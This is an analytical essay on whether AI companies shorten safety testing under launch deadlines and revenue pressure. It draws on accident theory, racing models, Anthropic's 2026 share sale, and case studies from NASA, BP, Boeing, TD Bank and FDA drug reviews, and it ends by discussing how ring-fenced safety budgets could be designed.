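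Records of how safety staff divided their time between incidents and preparation over several models could show whether safety teams at AI companies get trapped in emergency work. In a trapped team, the share of time spent on emergencies would stay high after the rush ended. OpenAI's testers were short of time in both 2024 and 2025, which is consistent with such a trap, but automated tests could also explain the 2025 schedule. The training pauses of 2026 are also relevant, because a company that stops producing new problems gives its safety staff a chance to catch up.

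### Drift towards the limit of safe operation

An organisation can also become less safe without any crisis. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied accidents in complex systems, pictured an organisation's way of working as a point moving inside three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if the point crosses one boundary, has an unbearable workload if it crosses another, and has accidents if it crosses the third.

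Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overwork. Both bring the organization closer to an accident. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and they tend to keep the ones that save money or effort. They notice when money or energy runs short, but they don't know exactly how far they can take these savings safely until an accident happens.

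Rasmussen thought well-protected systems were especially prone to this. If an organisation has several layers of protection, one can fail without visible effect because the others hold. Staff therefore get no warning when they neglect a layer, and several can weaken at the same time. An AI company might rely on testing, filters that block dangerous answers, and monitoring after release. The testers may accept a shorter test because the filters exist, while the people who maintain the filters assume the testers would have caught anything serious.

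A record without serious failures is weak evidence that shorter safety tests are safe. Suppose that shorter tests quadruple the chance of a serious failure, from 0.5% to 2% per launch. A company would still have an 82% chance of getting through ten launches without one, compared with 95% under the longer tests. Each launch without a serious failure would make the shorter tests look more reasonable.

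This drift could occur when models run late. A company might shorten testing from four weeks to two for one urgent launch, find that nothing goes wrong, and plan two weeks for the next model. In the 24-week plan, by contrast, testing would return to four weeks as soon as a project ran on time. Drift could be identified by comparing successive test plans to see whether the shortened time for one launch repeatedly became the normal time for the next. The shrinking test times reported at OpenAI are consistent with the drift Rasmussen described, though they don't establish that one hurried launch set the plan for the next.

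### The price of a week

So far nobody has weighed the costs of a delay against the risk. A company that did so might still cut its tests. Let *V* be the value to the company of launching one week earlier and *T* the number of weeks that it saves. Let *p* be the increase in the probability of a serious failure, *L* the total harm from such a failure, and *k* the share of the harm that falls on the company. A company that cares only about its own expected profit cuts testing when

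*V* × *T* > *p* × *k* × *L*

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of *V*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts the company's revenue at $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. A late model would cost it only part of that, since customers can go on using the old one. If the new model would add 10% to sales, a week's delay would cost about $130 million in revenue, and three weeks about $390 million. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, notes that Anthropic must pay for much of its computing capacity whether it uses it or not. If the delay left chips idle, costs would therefore fall little, and most of the lost revenue would be lost profit.

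Now suppose that three fewer weeks of testing raise the probability of a serious failure by one percentage point, and that the failure would do $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. A company that bore all of it would keep testing, but one that bore a tenth would expect to lose only $100 million from the added risk. It would cut the tests and gain $290 million on average, while everyone else would lose $900 million. In this example, the company keeps the tests only if at least 39% of the harm falls on it.

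Cutting safety work can be the right decision when the possible harm is smaller. If a failure would cost $20 billion in total, the expected harm is $200 million. That is less than the delay would cost, so the company should launch even if it would have to pay for all of the harm.

For very large harms, *k* is capped because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic told investors the damages from a catastrophic incident could be so great that it could not insure against them. Without insurance, a company pays for more of a moderate accident itself, which should make it more careful. In a catastrophe, the victims would bear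 whatever the company's assets couldn't cover.

A manager also has to estimate *p* before seeing the results of the tests that would help measure it. One who wants to keep the launch date can sincerely believe a low estimate.

Internal launch memos could show whether companies make this calculation, even informally. If companies do, we would expect them to cut safety more when more revenue is at stake, and less when they expect to be liable for the harm. Anthropic's pause before training its next model is only weak evidence against a pure profit calculation, even though it lasted more than a month at a time of very high revenue. Anthropic paused to protect the model's files from theft. A stolen model would harm Anthropic itself, so *k* is unusually high for that risk, and a company interested only in profit might have waited too. A long delay over a danger that falls mainly on other people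 would be stronger evidence.

### Racing a rival

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a competition between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *m*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI is safe.

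A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. Here *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *m* / (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. With *m* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 80%. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions. A larger *m*, which means that skill matters more relative to recklessness, also raises the safety level.

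The result for teams that know one another's capabilities is closer to the problem of a late model. The leader then sets its safety level, *s*, at *d*/*e*, where *d* is its lead over the runner-up. The runner-up could win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*, which would give it a payoff just under that amount. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. The runner-up therefore gains by undercutting the leader only once *s* exceeds *d*/*e*, so the leader can safely be careful up to that level. With *e* at 0.8, a lead of 0.4 supports a safety level of 0.5. If a delay halves the lead, the safety level falls to 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

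The teams in this model bear the full cost of a disaster and still take large risks. Making a company pay for the harm it causes would therefore not be enough here, though it would solve the problem in the price-of-delay example. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) similarly argues that competitive pressure could lead companies to deploy AI unsafely "despite this being in no one's best interest".

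Armstrong and his coauthors also found, to their surprise, that teams take less care when they have more information about capability, and the most care when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This finding does not cover companies disclosing their safety spending to rivals.

The percentages are not reliable forecasts, because the model is simpler than the real industry. It has one race with one prize, while real companies launch several AI systems a year and regularly overtake one another. In the model, all teams also know exactly how much risk a given shortcut adds, they can't make agreements, no government can intervene, and safety never makes a product better. The direction of the main results seems more plausible than their size.

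A good study would follow one company over time and check whether it spends longer on safety testing when it is clearly ahead of its rivals. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for a long time, when it had few close rivals, and later hurried its tests of GPT-4o. This fits the pattern, but the two launches differed in many other ways.

### Investors after the 2026 share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and its prospectus shows outsiders unusually clearly what a delay costs a frontier company. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue came from Claude models less than six months old. This figure somewhat overstates how much the company depends on new launches, since many customers who moved to a new model would otherwise have kept paying for the old one. But customers can also switch to a competitor, and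 Muppidi and Hirsch report that many have no long-term contract.

Anthropic's third quarter suggests that customers respond to how its models compare with others. Its revenue growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to about 45%, which thezvi attributes mainly to its models being weaker than those of OpenAI and others, though he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip.

Anthropic told investors that its models may improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept fewer limits, and that pauses in training could delay revenue, according to Yeni Şafak's report on the filing. By the end of September, the company had also committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express. It needs years of rapid growth to pay for that.

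Public ownership adds to the time pressure, because a listed American company reports its results every quarter. A launch that slips three weeks from mid-December into January moves sales from one report to the next, and shareholders may react strongly even if the model is just as good when it arrives. Anthropic's market value had already fallen from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading to closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

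But outside shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its seven cofounders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint a majority of the board. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports the company's warning that the directors' duties may conflict with its financial performance. Investors who dislike this can't remove the founders, but they can sell, which would make further fundraising more expensive and reduce the value of employees' shares. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), some investors might value the stock less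 because of the company's legal form.

At the end of June, Anthropic also held about $132 billion in cash and investments it could quickly turn into cash. The hypothetical three-week delay would cost $390 million, or about 0.3% of that. Anthropic could therefore afford a delay, though investors could make it unpleasant.

Several people told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to hold on to its safety culture as it grew, and the company replied that it remained true to its vision. Amodei said on the day of the listing that business and political pressure would not set the pace of the company's work. It is much too early to tell whether that will hold. It would help to compare the length of safety tests before and after November 2026, especially for models due near the end of a quarter. OpenAI, which plans to wait until 2027 to list, could be a rough comparison.

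### Reasons to doubt the problem

Some of the time that a deadline removes would have been wasted. The historian C. Northcote Parkinson joked in 1955 that work expands to fill the time available for it, and this presumably applies to evaluators too. Without an end date, they can keep repeating tests whose results would not change the decision. The first week of testing also tends to find the most problems. If each week uncovers 60% of the problems that remain, one week finds 60% of them and four weeks find 97%. Cutting the time from four weeks to one, a 75% reduction, then loses only about 38% of the findings. That is still a serious loss, and the problems that take longest to find may be among the worst.

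An unsafe release also costs the company money. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company might discover a model's abilities only after release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". But the lost time alone may not deter a company in a hurry. If cutting tests saves three weeks and a failure would lead to a six-week withdrawal, the gamble saves time on average if the chance of failure is below 50%. Most of the deterrence has to come from the prospect of losing customers, lawsuits or new regulation. Large business customers may be quite an effective deterrent, since they can cancel after an incident as easily as after a disappointing launch.

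Safety work may even bring a launch forward. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). A hospital or bank runs its own checks before adopting a model, and good test results should help it finish them sooner. Post-training that makes a model follow instructions reliably also leaves fewer faults to fix later. A manager with a late model has no commercial reason to cut this kind of work.

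Yet Amodei also says that safety has been expensive. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, listed actions by Anthropic that he thought conflicted with its stated concerns, including huge computing deals and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business and responded with his own list of costly choices, which included delaying a model called Mythos and adopting strict safeguards against the use of Claude for biological weapons. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the choices on Amodei's list had substantial costs, though he thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases.

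Both of Amodei's claims can be true because they concern different kinds of safety work. Customers notice whether a model follows instructions, and they will pay for one that does. They are much less likely to notice whether the company spent another two weeks testing if the model could help someone make a pathogen. Strict filters may also annoy biologists who have legitimate questions. When a model runs late, commercial interest should therefore protect work on reliability fairly well, but it gives much less protection to tests for rare catastrophes, whose victims would mostly not be customers.

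## What happened in other industries when safety competed with deadlines and costs?

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators read more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews. No outsider is known to have had similar access when examining an AI company's safety budget. Official investigators have also studied the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX and a decade of money laundering at TD Bank, and in each case they connected the harm to pressure to save time or money.

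That pressure took different forms. NASA and Boeing were trying to keep to a schedule, while BP ordered spending cuts. TD Bank kept its budget flat as its business grew, which can weaken safety just as a cut can. The differences matter because each kind of pressure may need a different remedy. Delaying a launch, for example, would not have helped TD Bank, which was not working toward one.

### Columbia: a shrinking budget and a fixed date

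About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and broke through the edge of the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air got in through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure. All seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gave as much weight to NASA's history and culture as to the foam.

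*Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, reports that NASA's space shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade and that its workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. Some of the money went to the International Space Station, which was over budget. In 1994 the White House budget office insisted that NASA cover any station overruns from its human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. In 1997 alone NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station, even though the ageing shuttle needed more maintenance every year.

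Several reviewers told NASA the cuts were safe. A 1994 review found the savings had come mostly from efficiency. In 1995 an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended reducing safety and quality-assurance work "without reducing safety". NASA's independent safety panel called this complacent. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was dismantling a system in which government and contractor engineers checked each other's work. By 2000 NASA's leaders accepted that the staff cuts had gone too far and started hiring again.

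By 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA risked losing political support for expanding it. NASA set a deadline of 19 February 2004 to launch Node 2, the section that would complete the station's American core. The date was realistic at first, but in the summer of 2002 technical problems grounded the entire shuttle fleet. NASA kept the date, which left it needing ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months.

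Managers then took extra risks to save time. They narrowed the tests on station hardware, reduced the shuttle's structural inspection requirements, ran more tasks in parallel and planned to work through holidays. Seven flight controllers on Columbia's last mission lacked current certification, and the board thought managers had either accepted the delay in recertifying them or been too busy to notice it. NASA headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch. In December 2002 the programme managers told NASA's administrator that Node 2 would most probably launch between 19 March and 19 April 2004, but they kept the earlier target date.

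In October 2002, during this rush, foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster on another shuttle flight. NASA had classified every earlier known loss of this kind as an "in-flight anomaly". This time managers put it in a less serious category, with an explanation due after the next launch, and then postponed that until after Columbia's launch. While Columbia was in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked about the foam mostly because it might delay the following flight.

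The board concluded that smaller budgets and camera teams after the earlier cuts had also weakened NASA's ability to film launches. Of the three ground cameras in a position to record the impact on Columbia, one lost track of the shuttle, one was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and one filmed only the upper side of the wing. Engineers therefore had no clear picture of the damage, and managers declined to ask for images of the wing in orbit.

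The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions about foam, and that there was "no straightforward answer" to whether tight budgets had threatened safe operation. Foam had been coming off the tank for years before anyone chose the 2004 date, and NASA had not fixed it under easier schedules. The pressure probably made managers less willing to stop and investigate a problem they already tended to tolerate. The board called the result gambling because small risks had accumulated until managers no longer knew the total. It recommended safety oversight with independent funding.

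### Texas City: spending cuts at an old refinery

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180 (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, 2007). Workers restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid and vapour escaped into the open air through a blowdown drum, a vessel for emergency discharges. Everyone who died was in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

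BP acquired the refinery when it merged with Amoco, which had already cut costs there. Shortly afterwards BP's chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at all the company's refineries, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found. Fixed spending covers costs that don't vary with output, such as maintenance and training, so the order cut heavily into work that prevents accidents. The refinery lost operators and training staff, and its equipment deteriorated, according to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, which summarizes the board's findings. Attempts to replace the drum, which dated from the 1950s, also failed because of the cost. In late 2004 refinery executives issued a "challenge" to cut the budget by another 25% in 2005.

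Merritt (2007), who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, told Congress that BP's own auditors had found a "checkbook mentality" at the Texas City refinery in 2003. Managers spent whatever money they had and didn't ask for enough to deal with the risks they had identified. BP cut the refinery's budget, and it also failed to increase it when its own staff found that the plant needed more.

BP disputed the board's conclusion. A spokesman said the company's own investigation had not named funding or budget decisions as root causes, according to EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast*. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a root cause, since workers overfilling a tower that morning is a much more immediate cause than a budget order from years before. The drum is the strongest evidence against BP's position, because money was one reason the company kept it and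 the flammable liquid came out of it.

The Chemical Safety Board also blamed production pressure for the BP accident, but this was constant pressure to keep the plant running rather than pressure to meet a particular deadline.

### The 737 MAX: a race with Airbus

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Democratic majority's staff on the House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months and published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

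Boeing was rushing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The House Transportation Committee's findings, reprinted in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, describe great financial pressure that led Boeing to cut costs, keep the MAX on schedule and avoid slowing its production line. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max* reports that senior managers had countdown clocks installed in conference rooms. Boeing also cut the hours set aside for testing cockpit systems, according to AirInsight.

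Boeing's deadline is hard to separate from its cost-cutting, because the company wanted an aircraft that was both quick and cheap to develop. It is also hard to show that either one led to the crashes. Boeing's engineers wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unexpected movement by MCAS within seconds, and they could have made the same mistake on a generous schedule. More testing might have exposed it, but only if some of the lost testing hours would have gone to MCAS. Some of the warnings about schedule pressure date from 2018, a year after the aircraft entered service, so they came too late to affect its original design.

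The committee also blamed engineering failures, deception by the company and serious errors by the government's own overseers, according to *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020). There is strong evidence that Boeing put its staff under heavy schedule pressure, but the evidence that this pressure caused the fatal design is weaker than the committee's report suggests. One party's staff wrote the report, so it doesn't have the standing of a bipartisan finding.

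### TD Bank: a budget that stood still

From January 2014 to October 2023, TD Bank's senior executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which no budget was supposed to rise from one year to the next. The bank had no launch deadline to meet and did not need to cut anything. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, the rule covered the bank's controls against money laundering. Banks must watch for customers who move criminal money, usually with software that flags suspicious transactions for staff to investigate.

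The bank grew and took on riskier business, but from 2014 through 2022 it added no new rules for which patterns its monitoring software should flag. The software covered only about 8% of transaction volume, because it left out most cheques and all domestic transfers through the clearing network that handles payments such as wages, according to court documents from the U.S. Department of Justice. Between January 2018 and April 2024, about $18.3 trillion went unmonitored.

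Three criminal networks took advantage, moving more than $670 million through TD Bank, according to Rev's *Merrick Garland Announces Legal Actions Against TD Bank*. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* reports that members of one network piled cash on the bank's counters, and that another allegedly made withdrawals from cash machines at 40 to 50 times the daily limit for personal accounts. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024. It paid more than $3 billion in penalties and accepted a $434 billion limit on the assets of its American banks, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024).

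When a business grows, a flat budget for checks gradually covers less of it, even though there is no cut for an auditor to find. Suppose a bank's transactions grow by 8% a year and its budget always pays for the same number of checks. After nine years its transactions have doubled, so it checks half the share that it used to.

The cause is better established here than in the other three cases because, as NYU Compliance & Enforcement notes, the bank agreed on the facts with prosecutors. But a plea agreement is a negotiated document, and the budget rule doesn't explain everything. The bank's executives also put a convenient "customer experience" ahead of its controls, and at least one scheme involved five of the bank's own employees, whom a larger budget might not have stopped.

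| Case | Deadline | Spending cut | Budget that lagged behind the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | Clear effect on the work, possible effect on the foam decisions | Fewer staff, weaker launch cameras | Ageing shuttles needed more money and got less |
| Texas City | None established | Main cause, according to the Chemical Safety Board | Too little money for known risks |
| 737 MAX | Clear pressure, indirect link to the software | Fewer test hours, among other savings | Not a main finding |
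| TD Bank | None | None needed | Main cause |

A rule that stopped managers from taking money from a safety budget to rescue a late project would have kept the $190 million in the shuttle programme in 1997, but it would not have helped at TD Bank, where nobody took money from the budget.

### What happens across many companies

Researchers can compare many decisions or firms, including those where nothing went wrong, instead of starting from a disaster. The study closest to the problem of a late AI model is about drugs.

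The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) promises to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months of an application, or six months for priority drugs. No law forces it to keep these deadlines, but its average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. To find out whether the deadlines had made approvals less safe, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined the approval times of all the new types of drug that the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

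A 2008 paper by Carpenter and his colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were four to five times as likely as others to later need a serious safety warning or leave the market, according to Relias Media's *News Briefs*. One was the painkiller Vioxx, which increased the risk of heart attacks. The FDA then found mistakes in the paper's data, and Carpenter published new figures in July 2008. In these, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem. He said that the FDA's own records also contained errors and that his conclusion still held, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

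Fifteen percent of 88 drugs is about 13, so allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 24%, and the size of the effect is very uncertain. In the original figures, drugs approved after the deadline did better than those approved just before it, which suggests that reviewers were rushing to finish in time. Reviewers may also have taken longer over drugs that were riskier to begin with, but if that explained the pattern, the drugs approved after the deadline should have done worst. Carpenter and his colleagues recommended relying more on staff and less on deadlines, Psychiatric Times reports.

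An earnings forecast is a little like a launch date, in that it's public and missing it even narrowly can be expensive. eBay's shares fell 22% when the company missed the forecast for one quarter of 2004 by a cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) looked for signs that managers compromise safety to meet such targets. They combined government injury records with earnings data for 868 American firms from 2002 to 2011, for a total of 35,350 yearly observations of individual workplaces, according to their article as reposted by Metroforensics (2017).

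OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts to meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports about 42 injuries or illnesses a year per 1,000 workers at firms that met or barely beat their forecasts, compared with 37 at firms that missed or comfortably beat them. After the researchers allowed for other differences between firms, the rate was still 5 to 15% higher in the first group. They linked the difference to heavier workloads and to unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which managers can easily postpone.

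Firms that only just reach their targets could be worse managed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the forecasts caused the injuries. The danger seems to come from targets that are barely within reach, rather than from investors' attention itself. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at firms that more analysts follow, perhaps because analysts ask about safety.

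Workplaces also become more dangerous when firms are short of money. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rose with a firm's debts and with unexpected losses of cash, and fell with unexpected gains. Their injury data came from an annual Bureau of Labor Statistics survey (Carrier Management, 2016). An earlier draft, Cohn and Wardlaw (2013), *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety*, allowed for permanent differences between workplaces, so the result on debt doesn't simply reflect indebted firms owning more dangerous factories. Injuries also reduced a firm's value substantially, which suggests that shareholders often lost more than the firm saved. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse after firms broke the conditions of their loans and creditors pushed them to cut costs.

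The evidence on airlines is less consistent. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that among 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, the less profitable ones had more accidents and other incidents, especially if they were smaller. A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their goal. Every 10% of distance from the goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*.

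The two studies disagree about airlines that are doing very badly. They cover different periods, and Rose looked at an airline's profitability rather than how close it came to its own goal. The later result fits with Caskey and Ozel's, since managers have the most reason to cut corners when a small saving decides whether the company meets its target. For an AI company, this would make a model running one week late a greater threat to the testers than one running six months late that can no longer meet its date. But NASA's managers kept cutting even after they expected to miss their date, which is a reason not to rely on this pattern.

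*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), which examines American mines, is the most relevant study for companies with plenty of money. It used changes in world metal prices, which a single mine can't control. When prices rose, injuries and safety violations rose substantially. At higher prices, every hour spent on safety cost a mine more in lost sales. But when a mine received extra cash without an extra reason to hurry, injuries fell. Frontier AI companies are in the position of mines during a boom, because a week of testing costs them more when a new model would earn more.

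### What investigations can't establish

Investigators of a disaster don't look at the companies that took the same risks without having a disaster. Suppose 60% of oil refineries cut their budgets in the 1990s. Investigators would then find that about 60% of the refineries that exploded had recently cut their budgets, even if the cuts had made no difference. To measure the effect of cuts, they would also need to know how often refineries that didn't cut their budgets exploded.

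In 1989, before most of the cuts to the shuttle budget, a congressional research office estimated that each flight had a 97 to 99% chance of bringing the shuttle back. At those odds, NASA had between a 59% and a 93% chance of losing at least one shuttle in the 88 flights it made from 1988 to Columbia's last, so an accident would have been likely even if the budget had stayed the same. NASA lost one shuttle in its first 25 flights and one in the next 88. That record gives no sign that flying became more dangerous during the cuts, but two accidents are far too few to measure a change in risk.

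Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. José Garcia's letter to the president now reads like a prediction, but a large agency receives many warnings, and people seldom reprint the ones that turned out to be wrong. Investigators also tend to find the kind of cause they look for. The Columbia board suspected early on that NASA's history and culture had contributed to the accident, so it widened its inquiry to include them.

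Hindsight can also affect what witnesses say. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the chairman of the accident investigation board as saying that every manager denied there had been schedule pressure, while every ordinary worker reported a lot of it. Managers had reputations to protect, and workers may have remembered ordinary deadlines as ominous after seven colleagues died. The board believed the workers, with good reason, because charts that managers presented in December 2002, weeks before the accident, showed how many days of margin remained and what they had done to gain more. Investigations are most reliable when they use documents like these, which people wrote before they knew what would happen.

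So the four cases are good evidence that pressure changes the way people work, but only weak evidence of how often that ends in disaster. The statistical studies give some idea of frequency, but mostly for ordinary injuries. We can't infer from a 12% rise in workplace injuries how much more likely a catastrophe becomes, because cut hands and refinery explosions often have quite different causes.

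### How far the comparison extends to AI companies

At NASA, earlier delays used up the spare time, the final date stayed fixed, and managers praised staff who found extra days. This part of NASA's experience carries over most easily, because an AI company with a late model could behave in exactly the same way. The company could also keep the same kind of chart as NASA, and an outsider could learn more about a safety cut from that chart than from an annual budget.

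TD Bank's experience is directly relevant to monitoring at AI companies. Epoch AI puts the growth of OpenAI's computing power at roughly fourfold a year. If model activity grew at that rate and monitoring stayed the same size, the share of activity monitored would fall to a quarter of its original level after one year and a sixteenth after two. The bank took about nine years to get into serious trouble, and an AI company that applied the same rule could get there much sooner.

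Spending cuts like BP's are a weaker parallel. BP was saving money at an old plant, whereas the leading AI companies have been adding staff and chips very quickly. Their safety work is more likely to run short of time or get a smaller share of spending than to have its budget cut by 25%, at least until investors provide less money.

The refinery and the shuttle deteriorated while managers postponed repairs, and an inspector could see the corrosion. AI has no close equivalent to this physical wear, but safeguards can still become inadequate when companies neglect them, because attackers find ways around old filters and new models have abilities that old tests don't cover. This can happen within months and without any visible sign.

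AI companies also lack an established accident rate. Rose could compare airlines over three decades, and Caskey and Ozel had tens of thousands of observations. AI companies release a few frontier models a year, and the worst accidents they worry about have not happened. If rushed testing doubled the chance of a serious failure from 1% to 2% per launch, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 rushed launches and 2,300 unhurried ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They will have to study more frequent events, such as the number of serious faults that testers find in each week of testing or the number discovered only after release.

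Frontier AI has no regulator as experienced as the FDA or the agencies that oversee aviation and banking. This makes safety cuts harder to discover, because nobody routinely collects the kind of records that made these four investigations possible. Such a regulator may do less to prevent cuts than to expose them. The House committee found that the aviation regulator had given in to pressure from Boeing, and TD Bank's executives kept the budget flat despite repeated warnings from regulators and auditors.

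## Does ring-fencing a safety budget work?

A ring-fenced budget is one that managers may not move to another purpose without a special decision. Governments and regulators have used ring-fences to protect spending on railways, nuclear plants, aircraft safety and public health, with mixed results. A ring-fence usually keeps money on its stated purpose, but it doesn't stop an organisation from cutting similar work outside the fence, or whoever sets the amount from lowering it later. How much it protects depends on details that public promises often leave out.

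### How to build one

A company that ring-fences a safety budget first chooses which resource to protect. Protecting one leaves the others open to cuts, so to safeguard testing when a model runs late, the company has to reserve days for testers to work with the finished model, as well as money and compute.

A company that ring-fences a safety budget can pledge a fixed amount or a percentage. Suppose it owns 100 units of compute and pledges 20 of them to safety. If its compute triples every year, it will own 2,700 units after three years, and it can keep its promise while safety's share falls from 20% to 0.7%. If it had pledged 20% of whatever it owned at the time, its safety teams would have 540 units by then. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge was the weaker, fixed kind, since it covered only the chips secured by July 2023.

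A percentage has the opposite weakness. If the company's stock falls from 100 units to 50, a 20% share falls from 20 units to 10, while a fixed pledge of 20 units stays the same. The company can cover both cases by promising whichever is larger.

A percentage reserve also depends on which total it is calculated from. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute for research and reserves 10% of them for safety. If it reclassifies 400 of the research units as product development, the reserve falls from 100 units to 60 without breaking any rule. A percentage of total compute is safer because relabelling work doesn't change the total.

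The period over which a safety budget is measured matters most when a model is late. A company that promises safety teams 10% of its compute, averaged over a year, could keep that promise while giving them nothing in the eight weeks before a launch and 11.8% in the other 44 weeks. The testers would then have no chips when they needed them. A strict weekly quota would prevent this, but evaluators need many chips in some weeks and few in others. The company could instead promise 10% over the year and at least 5% every week.

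Rules for unspent funds are straightforward for money, which an organisation can save, but chip-hours can't be saved. If a safety team lends its chips to a late model, it can only be repaid with chips later. A fast-growing company can do this easily because the same amount becomes a smaller share of its stock. Ten units are a tenth of a stock of 100, but only a thirtieth of the stock a year later if it has tripled.

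England's ring-fenced public health grant comes with written conditions on how local councils use it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Public health ring-fenced grant financial year 2026 to 2027* (2026) gives councils £4.404 billion, of which they must spend at least £152.8 million on helping smokers quit and £1.1 billion on drug and alcohol services. Councils keep any unspent money in a reserve under the same conditions. Each council's chief financial officer and director of public health must both certify how it used the grant. If a council breaks the conditions, the government can withhold payments or demand the money back.

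An AI company would also need to list in advance the grounds for releasing protected resources, because a manager whose model is late will tend to see the delay as an emergency. For example, it might allow resources to be diverted to other work when attackers are exploiting a model already in service, but not when a launch has slipped. The penalty is harder to copy, because England's government can take money back from a council, while a company that fines itself only moves money between its own accounts.

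### When protected money replaces other money

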